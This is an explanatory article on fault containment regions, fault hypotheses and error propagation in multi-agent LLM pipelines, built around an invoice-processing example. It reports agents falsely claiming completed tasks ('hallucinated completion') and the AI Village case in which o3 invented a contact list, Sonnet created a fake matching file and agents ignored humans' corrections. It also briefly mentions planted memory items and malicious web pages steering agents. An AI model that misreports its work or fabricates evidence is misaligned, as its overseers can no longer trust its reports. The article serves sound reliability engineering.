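# Fault containment regions in agentic AI systems

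## Faults, errors and the parts of an agent pipeline

A fault containment region is a part of a computer system that engineers assume fails independently of the other parts. Engineers who build aircraft computers and other safety-critical systems divide them into such regions so that one broken component cannot bring down the rest. Classically, a region is a piece of hardware, such as a processor with its own power supply. Agentic AI systems raise the same problem with different components. An agent here is a program in which a large language model reads material, chooses the next step and acts through other software. Developers often connect several agents in a chain, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, points out that an error nobody checks can travel down the chain.

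A processor that loses power stops sending messages, which its neighbours can detect, but an agent that misreads a document typically keeps running and sends a well-formed message, on time, that contains a false statement. Whether the old containment methods still work depends largely on this difference. Describing it exactly requires the terms fault, error and failure, which most people use more or less interchangeably.

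### From fault to error to failure

The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and it is all that people outside the system see. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

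Neither step in this chain is inevitable. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, and an error stays latent until some mechanism detects it. An error may also never cause a failure, because the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it or never use it.

One hardware example is a logic gate with one input shorted to ground, which engineers model as a line stuck at 0 (Nelson, *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, 1990). If that line carries the eights digit of a binary number into an adder, 5 + 2 still comes out right, because 5 is 0101 in binary and already has a 0 in that place. But 9 + 2 comes out as 3, because 9 is 1001 and reaches the adder as 0001. The short circuit is the fault, the 3 in the result register is the error, and the computer has failed if the 3 goes out to a valve or a cockpit display.

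Suppose an agent reads invoices, and a supplier prints the sum as "4.800,0 EUR", using the continental style of a point for thousands and a comma for the decimal. The model treats both marks as thousands separators and writes 48000. The fault is the model's tendency to misread this format, which lies dormant on every invoice with a more familiar layout. The error is the number 48000 in the agent's working text. Once the agent sends that number on, the agent has failed, though the system around it has not. Avižienis and colleagues classify the failure of one component as an external fault for the component that receives its service. When the receiver takes in the wrong number, its own state contains an error and the chain begins again.

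The definitions fit the language-model case less well than the gate. An engineer can confirm a shorted input with a probe, but in a model with many billions of parameters the cause usually remains a hypothesis. A reviewer could just as well place the fault in the instructions, which never mentioned number formats. The definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error allows for this uncertainty. The fault is also harder to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which an engineer can trigger at will, from elusive ones, which appear only under conditions that are hard to recreate. Developers commonly run language models with some randomness in word choice, so the model may read the same invoice correctly the second time, and the fault then behaves like an elusive one.

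### The parts of an agent pipeline

The invoice reader belongs to an agent pipeline, in which several language-model agents pass messages to one another and act through tools. Each agent is built around a model, which takes in text, produces text and retains nothing between calls. The context is everything the model receives in a call: its instructions, the document, earlier messages and the results of previous actions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the context, stores the agent's state and calls the tools. A tool is a function such as a database query or a bank transfer. The model cannot move money itself, but it can write a request in an agreed format, which the harness then executes.

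Agents may also share a memory that several of them read and write. An orchestrator determines which agent runs next and what input it gets; it can be a few lines of ordinary code or another language model. In frameworks such as MetaGPT and AutoGen, developers specify the agents' roles, prompts and coordination rules by hand, according to *GraphTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing failures in such systems. Newer systems automate some or all of that work. In a fully automated system, software generates the plan of which agent sends messages to which, and no engineer needs to design it.

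How agents are arranged affects which failures can occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) contrasts agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace with agents that each hold their own private context. Losing the conversation history is a failure of the shared arrangement with no counterpart in the private one. Private contexts have their own failures, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover.

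The example from here on is an invoice pipeline of the shared kind. It has three agents and a tool:

- The Reader extracts the amount and the account number from the supplier's document.
- The Matcher compares them with the purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price.
- The Approver decides whether to pay.
- The payment tool transfers the money.

An orchestrator written in ordinary code runs the agents in that order, and a record in shared memory holds each agent's findings. As above, the example error is that the Reader reports 48,000 euros for a 4,800-euro invoice.

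The parts of an agent pipeline tend to go wrong in different ways. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) collects lists of failures that companies and developers have met in deployment. Many occur in the harness and tools and are familiar to any systems engineer, such as timeouts, failed tool calls, scheduled jobs that never start, and exhausted resources. Others occur in shared stores, such as stale reads, where an agent uses a value that another agent has since replaced. Only some are specific to the model. The clearest example is "hallucinated completion", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not.

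A pipeline can also fail when every part works as designed. Suppose the Reader reports amounts including sales tax, while purchase orders list them without it. Each agent follows its instructions, and the Matcher rejects every invoice. In the 2004 vocabulary, the fault lies in the specification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions among working components, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole.

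### The classes of failure

Engineers classify failures by how much they can still assume about the failed component. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) orders these classes so that each contains the ones before it. A crash is a special case of omission because a crashed component sends no more messages. Omission is in turn a special case of timing failure, since an omitted message never meets its deadline.

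| Class | What the failed component does | In the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Halts or loses its internal state | The Reader's process dies halfway through a document |
| Omission | Skips a message it should send or take in | One invoice out of forty never reaches the Matcher |
| Timing | Delivers too early or too late | The amount arrives after the day's payments have gone out |
| Wrong value | Gives the same incorrect result to every receiver | The Reader reports 48,000 euros to everyone |
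| Byzantine | Anything at all | The Reader reports 4,800 euros to the Matcher and 48,000 to the Approver |

Textbooks call this an order of severity, where severity means how hard a failure is to design against, not how much damage it does. A flight computer that crashes during landing does more harm than one that writes a wrong digit into a maintenance log.

The last two rows differ in consistency. Barborak and colleagues rank a wrong value as milder than a Byzantine fault because all outside observers see the same thing. If the Reader sends 48,000 to everyone, the Matcher receives the number the Approver will act on. In the Byzantine case, the Reader sends 4,800 to the Matcher and 48,000 to the Approver. The Matcher correctly confirms 4,800, and the Approver relies on that confirmation to release 48,000. This can happen without an attack, because a model that composes two messages separately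 can put different figures in them.

Barborak and colleagues place the fail-stop fault, in which a component halts and alerts the others, below crash at the mild end of the scale. A related ideal is the fail-silent component, which gives either a correct output or none. Designers value such components because other components can use any output they receive without checking it.

Crash, omission and timing faults affect whether or when a message arrives, so a receiver can detect them with a clock and a deadline. To detect a wrong value that arrives on time, the receiver must know something about what the right value would be.

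### Wrong values in the classical theory

The classical theory of faults covers wrong output as well as crashes, although people who write about language-model agents sometimes contrast them with traditional computers that simply crash. Avižienis and colleagues list content failures alongside timing failures, and they allow for content in the form of text, images or sound as well as numbers. A 2017 draft by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, the international standards group on vulnerabilities in programming languages, describes value failures in which the client goes on computing with the corrupted values and so spreads further errors. That description fits the invoice pipeline unchanged. Blanton (2026), a university course on distributed systems, still includes the wrong reply among the standard classes of failure.

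The closest precedent for the agent's typical mistake appears in a report by the Software Engineering Institute (2016) on AADL, a language for describing the architecture of embedded systems. The report divides value errors into those that a receiver can detect from the value itself, such as an out-of-range number, and those that a receiver cannot recognise from the information available, such as a rounding error that leaves the value within range.

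A semantic error here means a message or stored item that is well formed and on time but whose content is false or wrong for the task. Most semantic errors fall into the Institute's undetectable category, but that depends on the "information available" to the component checking them. A component that has only the Reader's message cannot tell that the figure of 48,000 euros is wrong, while one that also has the purchase order easily can.

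Such errors occur more often with agents and are harder to detect. Hardware engineers went to some expense to make wrong values rare. Nelson describes commercial machines in which two processors run the same instructions in lockstep while a circuit compares their outputs, so that a fault in one shows up as a mismatch. The machine can then stop instead of passing on a bad result. Krakowiak (2009), in *Middleware Architecture with Patterns and Frameworks*, describes the general technique, called fail-fast, which stops a component as soon as a check detects an error and notifies its users. Krakowiak can then adopt the working assumption that components either work or stop, but developers of language-model agents have no such assurance.

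The evidence on frequency is suggestive but not conclusive. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 failure modes in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the groups' shares, from a set of slightly more than 200 runs, as 42 percent for poor system design, 37 percent for misalignment between agents and 21 percent for inadequate verification of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations. It reports a prevalence of 15.7 percent for repeated steps, 11.8 percent for disregard of the task instructions, 9.1 percent for approval of erroneous output and 6.2 percent for stopping too early. Of these modes, stopping too early most resembles a crash or an omission.

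Most of these modes describe agents that keep running but do the wrong thing. However, MAST does not follow the classical fault classes, and its categories cover conduct over a whole conversation, so these figures don't give a ratio of wrong values to crashes. Agents also fail in the classical ways. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents that involved runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. A timer or a spending limit is enough to detect these failures.

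### Why no type check or exception catches the 48,000

Suppose the Reader's message is a structured record with an amount, a currency and an account number, and the harness validates it before the Matcher runs. The record parses, the currency is on the permitted list, and the account number is the supplier's own. The amount, 48000, also passes, because a type check tests whether a value belongs to a permitted set, in this case the positive numbers.

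An error-detecting code, as Nelson describes it, makes most possible words invalid. If *m* bits of information travel in a word of *n* bits, only 2^*m* of the 2^*n* possible words are legitimate, and the decoder flags all the others. Detection depends on the distance between legitimate words. If two of them differ in only one bit, an error in that bit turns one into the other, and the decoder cannot detect it. European account numbers in the IBAN format carry two check digits for this reason, and a change to any one digit makes the whole number invalid. Amounts of money lack this protection. An error that changes 4,800 to a nearby number, or to 48,000, produces another legitimate amount, so it cannot be detected from the number alone.

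Exceptions don't help either, because software raises one when it cannot carry out an operation, such as opening a missing file or dividing by zero, and every operation on 48,000 can go ahead. The harness could refuse amounts above some ceiling, but a company that sometimes pays 50,000 euros for machinery has to set the ceiling higher than that. Krakowiak notes that such plausibility checks add little overhead but often have low coverage, meaning that they catch only a small share of actual errors, because the range of plausible values is usually wide.

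That leaves the Matcher, which has the purchase order, and the figure there never passed through the Reader. Subtracting one figure from the other would reveal a discrepancy of 43,200 euros. But the Matcher is a language model, and whether it gives the discrepancy enough weight depends on its instructions and how it interprets them. It might assume that the supplier has billed ten deliveries at once. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of agents that estimated probabilities. The later stages did not check that the earlier stage's evidence had any substance before they committed to a confident figure.

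If the Matcher lets the amount through, the Approver receives a record that two agents agree on, and the payment tool executes a valid instruction to pay a valid account. Under the 2004 definitions, the pipeline as a whole fails only at that point, because the company has paid ten times what it owed. The run's log contains four completed steps and no exception.

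## What a fault containment region is and how to draw one

In the invoice pipeline, one misread number passed through three agents and resulted in a bank transfer. To stop such an error, a designer has to know which components a single fault can affect and which will keep working. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) defines a fault containment region as a set of subsystems with one or more common resources "that can be affected by a single fault", and the set "is assumed to fail independently" of other regions. A designer can find the shared resources by listing what the components have in common, but also has to justify the assumption that regions fail independently.

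The idea of a fault containment region grew out of attempts to fly aircraft by computer. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994) describes how NASA and the US Navy flew an F-8 fighter between 1971 and 1973 with a surplus Apollo computer in place of the mechanical linkage between pilot and control surfaces. Three computers replaced the single one in 1976. The Space Shuttle carried four, plus a fifth with independently written software. Designers at the time often assumed that spare computers were enough and overlooked how a fault or a wrong value in one machine could reach the others. Lala and Harper recall that it was easy to build a redundant system that failed more often than a single computer.

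FTMP and SIFT, two research computers, were early examples of machines that met formal requirements for tolerating any single hardware fault. The Draper Laboratory built FTMP, and its 1991 paper *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems* (Harper, Alger and Lala) defines a fault containment region as a collection of components that works correctly whatever logical or electrical fault occurs outside it. Conversely, a fault inside the region cannot make hardware outside it fail.

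A short calculation shows why independence matters. Kopetz gives the example of a system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, built from components that each fail once in a million hours. Suppose three such computers vote on every output, and technicians replace any broken one after each one-hour flight. The system fails if two computers break in the same hour, and if they fail independently, the probability of that is about three in a trillion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. That is ten times the allowed rate, and adding a fourth computer with the same weakness would not help.

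### The fault hypothesis

Designers record their assumptions about regions in a fault hypothesis, which states the faults a system must tolerate. Kopetz calls it the most important document in designing a fault-tolerant system and lists five things it must contain. The example in the slides is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for cars and aircraft in which networked computers send messages at preset times.

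- **Unit of failure.** The hypothesis names the regions. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, each computer on the network is one region.
- **Failure modes.** It states how a region may misbehave. Here a computer may do anything at all.
- **Frequency.** It gives a rate for each failure mode. The slides assume that a chip breaks permanently less than once in 10 million hours. Temporary faults that make it fall silent occur less than once in 1,000 hours, and temporary faults that make it send something wrong less than once in 100,000 hours.
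- **Detection.** It explains how the system notices a failure and how long that takes. The computers in the example run an algorithm that keeps track of which of them are working.
- **State recovery.** It gives the time needed to repair corrupted state. The example system recovers from a single failure within two rounds of its message schedule. This needs its own entry because a fault that lasts a moment can leave a wrong value in memory indefinitely.

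The choice of failure mode largely determines how many regions a system needs. According to Kopetz, tolerating *k* failed regions takes *k* + 1 regions if they are fail-silent but 3*k* + 1 if they can behave arbitrarily. Tolerating a single fault therefore takes two computers in the first case and four in the second.

The design with fewer regions is dependable only if its assumption about how computers fail is correct. Assumption coverage is the extent to which the assumptions in the fault hypothesis hold in reality, and it limits the dependability of even a perfectly built system. (It is different from the coverage of a check.) Lala and Harper calculate that if a system may fail once in a billion hours and each of its computers fails once in 10,000 hours, fewer than one fault in 100,000 may be of a kind that defeats the design. To convince a certification authority of this, engineers would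 have to predict nearly every way a computer can go wrong. Lala and Harper therefore prefer to use extra regions and assume nothing about how a faulty computer behaves. Rushby's *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2001) defends arbitrary-fault designs on the same ground, because engineers then have no assumptions about faulty behavior to justify.

In these hypotheses, Rushby counts only physical faults, such as damage, ageing and cosmic rays, and requires strict certification to exclude design faults. A language model's tendency to misread a number format resembles a design fault, because every copy of the weights has it from the start. Developers have no process that can rule out such faults in a model. The reliability calculations for aircraft computers therefore do not apply to semantic errors, even when each agent runs on its own hardware.

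### Fault containment and error containment

According to Kopetz, regions can lose their independence in two ways. One is missing isolation, where a single fault damages several regions directly. For example, two computers on the same power supply both stop when it burns out. The other is error propagation, where a faulty region sends an incorrect message to a healthy one. The receiver's hardware is undamaged, but it computes from a wrong number.

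Fault containment prevents the first problem and error containment prevents the second. The Draper definition requires only that a fault inside a region not break *hardware* outside it. Lala and Harper note that wrong data can still cross the boundary, so they have redundant computers vote at several stages, from the sensor readings to the commands that move the control surfaces. An agent pipeline with good fault containment but no error containment would behave much like the invoice example, where the Reader's mistake crashes nothing but still causes 48,000 euros to leave the account.

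Error containment requires a detector, and Kopetz insists that it be in a different region from the component it checks, because otherwise the fault that corrupts the output can corrupt the check too. For example, a computer with failing memory might calculate a wrong brake pressure and then compare it with a limit that the same memory has corrupted. Only a fail-silent region can do without an outside detector. Asking the Reader to double-check its own amount has the same problem as the computer's check, because the Reader would use the same weights, the same instructions and a context that already contains the number 48000.

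Cost partly determines how far apart the two regions must be. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a guardian is a device that cuts a computer's connection if the computer tries to transmit outside its time slot. *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2003) explains that the guardian should ideally have its own clock and power supply and sit at some distance from the computer it watches. A prototype put the guardian and the computer on one chip to save money. Kopetz and Bauer accept this where the system can detect a violated assumption and shut down safely. For systems that must keep operating, they recommend moving the guardians into separate central hubs.

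### Where the boundary runs

In safety-critical applications, Kopetz counts a whole chip as one region, even if it contains two processors and one checks the other. A circuit diagram would show the processors as separate boxes, but they share a power supply, an earth connection and a clock. They also share a piece of silicon and the process that manufactured it, so physical damage or a flaw in the mask can affect both. Engineers can remove some of these dependencies but not all, so they cannot assume that an error detector on the chip is independent.

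Lala and Harper say a realistic region is a still larger unit, a whole computer with its memory and interfaces, because isolating every chip or circuit board is impractical. Each region needs its own power and clock, and its connections to other regions must withstand a short circuit to the highest voltage inside it. If the system has to survive flooding or a weapon hit, the regions must also be in different places.

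Both arguments concern hardware faults, and the boundary can be different for software faults. *Supporting Heterogeneous Applications in the DECOS Integrated Architecture* (El Salloum, Obermaisser and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which several programs, called jobs, share one computer. Partitions stop a faulty job from taking another job's processor time or overwriting its memory, so each job is a separate region for software faults. A broken processor still stops all the jobs, so together they are one region for hardware faults. If several jobs include the same add-on software layer, a bug in that layer can affect each of those jobs, but no others. *The Fault Assumptions in Distributed Integrated Architectures* (Obermaisser and Peti, 2007) argues explicitly for drawing separate regions for hardware and software faults.

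Fault containment regions depend on the class of fault, which makes the method usable for agents. A designer picks one class, lists the resources that such a fault could affect, and puts all agents that share any of those resources in the same region. The designer then repeats this for the next class.

### Regions in the invoice pipeline

Suppose the company adds a second Reader to guard against mistakes. It uses the same model and instructions as the first but runs in its own process on another server. The orchestrator passes an amount on only if both Readers report the same one.

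The two Readers are separate regions for a process crash, because if one crashes halfway through a document, the other still delivers its amount and the orchestrator detects that a result is missing. But both Readers can misread an invoice for "4.800,0 EUR" as 48000. The orchestrator then finds two matching amounts and passes on the wrong value. The Readers are therefore a single region for this misreading, no matter how far apart their servers are.

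The two Readers are in the same fault containment region because a single fault *can* affect both, even if it doesn't do so on every invoice. The model's randomness will probably lead one Reader to get the format right on some invoices where the other gets it wrong, and the comparison will then catch the error. But a designer who treats the Readers as independent is relying on this without knowing how often it will happen. Switching one Reader to a different model would help, but might not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a measurement in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

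Weights are only one of the resources that agents share. For each resource, the table shows whether two agents that share only that resource are in one region or two.

| Shared resource | One agent's process crashes | The resource is unavailable | The resource is wrong or misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Two regions | One: the provider withdraws the model | One: both misread "4.800,0" |
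| Provider | Two regions | One: an outage stops every call | One: an update changes how both agents behave |
| System prompt | Two regions | One: neither agent can start without it | One: the instructions omit number formats |
| Context | Two regions | One: both lose the conversation history | One: both reason from the same false statement |
| Memory | Two, unless the crash leaves a half-written record | One: neither can look up earlier findings | One: both read 48,000 from the record |
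| Retrieval source | Two regions | One: neither finds the purchase order | One: both use the same outdated price list |
| Credentials | Two regions | One: an expired key locks both out | One: a thief with the key can act as either agent |
| Harness | One, if both agents run inside the same process | One: neither can call a tool | One: a parsing bug corrupts the input of both |

Two agents are independent for a class of fault only if they share nothing through which such a fault could affect both. Running them in separate processes is usually enough for process crashes. But restarting a server stops every process on it, so agents on the same server are not independent for server restarts. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), a study of agents in software containers, treats ordinary restarts, replacements and shutdowns by the deployment platform as a source of failure even when the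 agents execute correctly.

Outages affect more agents at once but are relatively easy to notice if the harness reports them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a case where it did not. They searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator, which ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This turned a crash, which a timer can detect, into a wrong value. It also misled the people who labeled the failures in the dataset, who blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs. The logs of a second system contained no such crashes, so the frequency in Magentic-One is weak evidence about agents in general.

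Harness faults can also be mundane. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of the CrewAI framework whose external memory stopped storing anything. The software had added the agents' role names to the storage collection's name, which made the name too long. Such a fault affects every agent that relies on the store, whichever model the agent runs on.

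Updates are a less visible case. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises retesting any agent that has received a software update. When the whole pipeline runs on one model and the provider updates it, every agent needs retesting at the same time.

The hardest faults to contain are those in the last column, where the shared resource works but its content is wrong. A checksum can confirm that a stored item is exactly what some agent wrote, but as Wang and colleagues observe, this does not make the item correct, which depends on its source and meaning. They also used another language model to trace 95 failed runs back to the point where the first error entered, though no human checked its judgements. The error first appeared in the agents' plans, contexts or individual memories in 71 runs, and in the model or the hardware that runs it in only one.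 This count doesn't show that the model's weights were rarely at fault, because a misreading that originates in the weights first becomes visible as a false statement in the context.

Memory deserves particular scrutiny because it can connect agents that never exchange a message. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways shared memory fails: information leaks to agents that should not see it, outdated values spread, contradictory entries persist, and records of where items came from disappear. Retrieval carries a similar risk. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a malicious web page or planted memory item may enter a system once and later influence tool calls and messages between agents.

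Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a common digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name in the shared file system. Other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it was not real. The agents ran on different models, so an analysis of the weights alone would have put several of them in separate regions, even though they formed a single region for false items in shared storage.

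Reid and colleagues recommend auditing which agents share a base model, training data or prompting strategy. The AI Village case suggests extending the audit to everything in the table. It also shows why model diversity cannot replace checking what enters the shared store.

Once the regions are drawn, the designer of the invoice pipeline can write a fault hypothesis for the misreading. The unit of failure is the set of agents that read supplier documents with the same model, and the failure mode is a well-formed message with any amount in it. The designer has to measure the frequency by running tests on the company's own invoices. If the Reader misread one invoice in a thousand and processed a hundred an hour, it would make an error every ten hours on average, at least a hundred times as often as the most frequent chip fault in Kopetz's list.

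For detection, the designer could have ordinary code compare the amount with the purchase order. That code shares neither weights nor context with the Reader, though a bug in the harness could still affect both. For state recovery, restarting the Reader is not enough, because the 48,000 remains in the shared record and in any message that already contains it. The recovery time must include finding and correcting every copy.

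## How a wrong message spreads from agent to agent

After the Reader writes 48,000 into the shared record, the company loses money only if the figure also gets past the Matcher and the Approver. That depends on how often later steps remove errors and on whether an error already in the record makes further errors more likely.

### The chance that every step succeeds

In the simplest model, a task has *N* steps, each correct with probability *p* regardless of earlier steps. All the steps are then correct with probability *p*^*N*. At *p* = 0.99, this falls below one half at step 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run drops to *s*, which is about ln *s* / ln *p*. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore moves the point where that chance falls below one half from step 69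 to step 693.

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent, and that no agent corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real agents. The formula underestimates the chance of success when agents can recover from errors. For example, if the Matcher sends the invoice back and the Reader corrects the amount, the task succeeds despite a wrong step. But the formula overestimates that chance if one error makes the next more likely.

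Sinha and colleagues tested for the second effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of common words, each with a number. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell over the turns. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share contained errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting value, and each increase in the share of planted errors lowered it further.

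Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected, so the effect may be weak in agents built on recent reasoning models. The experiment also planted the errors in a model's own history, and a model may respond differently to errors in another agent's message.

Observations of working agents are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite figures for the coding agent SWE-agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. They warn that task difficulty may explain part of such gaps, because failed edits are more common on difficult tasks.

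*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if steps failed independently, and infers that errors at different steps are positively correlated. Correlation alone would not have this effect. Suppose one run in a hundred got every step wrong and the rest got every step right. Step accuracy would average 99 percent, and 99 percent of runs would succeed at any length. For success to fall faster than it would with independent steps, the error rate has to rise during the run, either because earlier errors cause later ones or because later steps are harder.

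### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang and colleagues use a three-state model to show why recovery matters. A run is clean while it contains no error, contaminated once an error enters it, and failed once the damage is irreversible. In the invoice pipeline, the run becomes contaminated when 48,000 enters the record and fails when the money leaves the account.

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run never recovers. The probability that a contaminated run recovers before it fails is therefore *r* / (*r* + *b*).

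Wang and colleagues chose the values 0.03 for *q* and 0.05 for *b* as illustrations rather than measuring them, and they compare a recovery rate of 0 with one of 0.25. The other rows of the table follow from the same equations.

| Recovery rate *r* | Runs not failed after 100 steps | Runs clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |
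| 0.50 | 77% | 73% |

Even a one-in-twenty chance that a contaminated run recovers at each step raises survival from 11 to 31 percent, with no change in the error rate *q*. Without recovery, a developer would have to halve *q* to get the same increase.

The recovery rate depends on the kind of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore splits the contaminated state in two. If an agent writes a malformed tool call, the software that executes it rejects it, and the agent can try again. A well-formed call with the wrong content runs without raising an error. The 48,000 is the second kind of error, so its recovery rate may be close to zero unless the designer adds a check.

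The detection rate can also fall as an error travels. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) estimates that, in a pipeline of four agents, a false claim escapes detection with probability 0.246 at the first boundary, 0.483 at the second and 0.893 at the third. Each agent rewrites what it receives, so later agents cannot compare the text with the original claim, and by the last boundary the information needed to check the claim may be gone.

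Multiplying the three probabilities gives a prediction that 10.6 percent of false claims survive to the end, but the measured share was 16.2 percent. This is probably because a claim plausible enough to pass one check is also more likely to pass the next. Multiplication similarly underestimates the chance that two computers with a common weakness fail together.

### What happened when researchers damaged the messages

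Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied the spread of errors by damaging messages on purpose, in more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work, and they ran them with three different models. An interceptor caught a message after the sender had written it and before the receiver read it, and then dropped, delayed or altered it. Zhou and colleagues placed it at three points:

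- **Request (I2).** One agent asks another agent or a tool to do something.
- **Observation (I3).** The result of an action comes back.
- **Evidence handoff (I4).** The agent that did the work passes its findings to an agent that will check them or make the decision.

They left out the very first message, which assigns the task (I1), because losing it could prevent the run from starting at all.

In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2 percent of those runs failed. In 1,457 runs, the fault visibly changed what the agents did or believed, but the task still succeeded.

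Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued past the damaged message without rejecting it and failed later. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent were silent, though the rate varied widely by type of fault.

| What the interceptor did | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Removed part of the evidence but left the message readable | 76.2% |
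| Changed the content | 26.3% |
| Sent an old message again | 10.0% |
| Dropped a request | 2.3% |
| Dropped the evidence handoff | 0% |
| Delayed the evidence past its deadline | 0% |

The rates for each fault type are more useful to a designer than the overall rate, which depends on the mix of faults that Zhou and colleagues chose to inject. The rates by type fit the older distinction between timing and value failures, though most failures from changed content produced an immediate rejection or stop.

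In some of these tasks, even a correct final answer counts as a failure if the run doesn't support it with the expected evidence. In one example from a discussion forum, the interceptor removed three required fields from a message, and the Verifier accepted what was left. The final answer was still correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. A company that cares only about the answer would count fewer failures, though an auditor might well agree with Zhou and colleagues that the evidence should count too.

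### Why a second path helped

Zhou and colleagues also compared three layouts. In the sequential layout, a Planner, a Worker, a Verifier and a Decision agent form a chain. In the hierarchical layout, a Supervisor gives the task to a Worker and receives the evidence back. The layout they call flat adds a link to the sequential chain that carries the Worker's evidence directly to the Decision agent.

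That one link made a large difference. With faults injected, the flat layout completed 53.0 percent of tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for the sequential layout and 3.2 percent for the hierarchical one. Switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent.

Nearly all of the gain came from faults at the evidence handoff, because the extra link carried a copy of the Worker's evidence that the interceptor had not touched. When the interceptor dropped the handoff to the Verifier, the flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's. When it corrupted the handoff, the difference was 42.3 points. For faults in requests and observations, the difference was less than one point, because the damage happened before the paths divided and affected both.

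The direct link was therefore in a different fault containment region from the damaged link, but only for faults that occurred after the split. A small follow-up experiment confirmed this. The flat layout succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the initial handoff, and in none of 18 runs when it affected every path.

In the invoice pipeline, a direct link from the Reader to the Approver would protect against the Matcher losing or garbling a message, but not against the Reader misreading "4.800,0 EUR" as 48,000, because the Reader would send the wrong figure down both paths. To catch that error, the second path has to start before the Reader, for example at the purchase order or the original document.

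The extra link also left most silent failures in place. In the runs with complete records, it cut the overall failure rate from 94.6 percent under the sequential layout to 32.1 percent, but the share of all runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 percent. Silent failures therefore rose from 18.6 to 51.6 percent of all failures. Almost all the silent failures involved incomplete or altered content. An engineer who counted only total failures would miss that the remaining ones were harder to notice.

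Like a second path, a later chance to look at the source can let an agent recover from a fault. In 110 website administration runs with one of the models, the interceptor dropped an observation while the agent was still browsing the site. The agent later received another table from the site in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which it never received another table failed. When the interceptor instead dropped the evidence handoff, after browsing had ended, none of the 110 runs succeeded. In the three-state model, the recovery rate had dropped to zero between these two stages.

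In a separate study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two ways to raise that rate. Resending dropped messages raised success from 0 to 100 percent. For partial content, they checked whether the evidence was complete and refetched it if it was not, which raised success from 55.6 to 100 percent. Each remedy did little for the fault the other fixed. Refetching worked only when it went back to the source, because another copy of corrupted evidence is still corrupted.

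### Does central coordination contain errors?

The poor result for the hierarchical layout seems to contradict a well-known claim in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper's abstract, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. The study first compared single agents with several arrangements of multiple agents in 180 configurations, which combined nine models, five arrangements and four sets of tasks. The paper's current version adds two sets of tasks, for 260 configurations.

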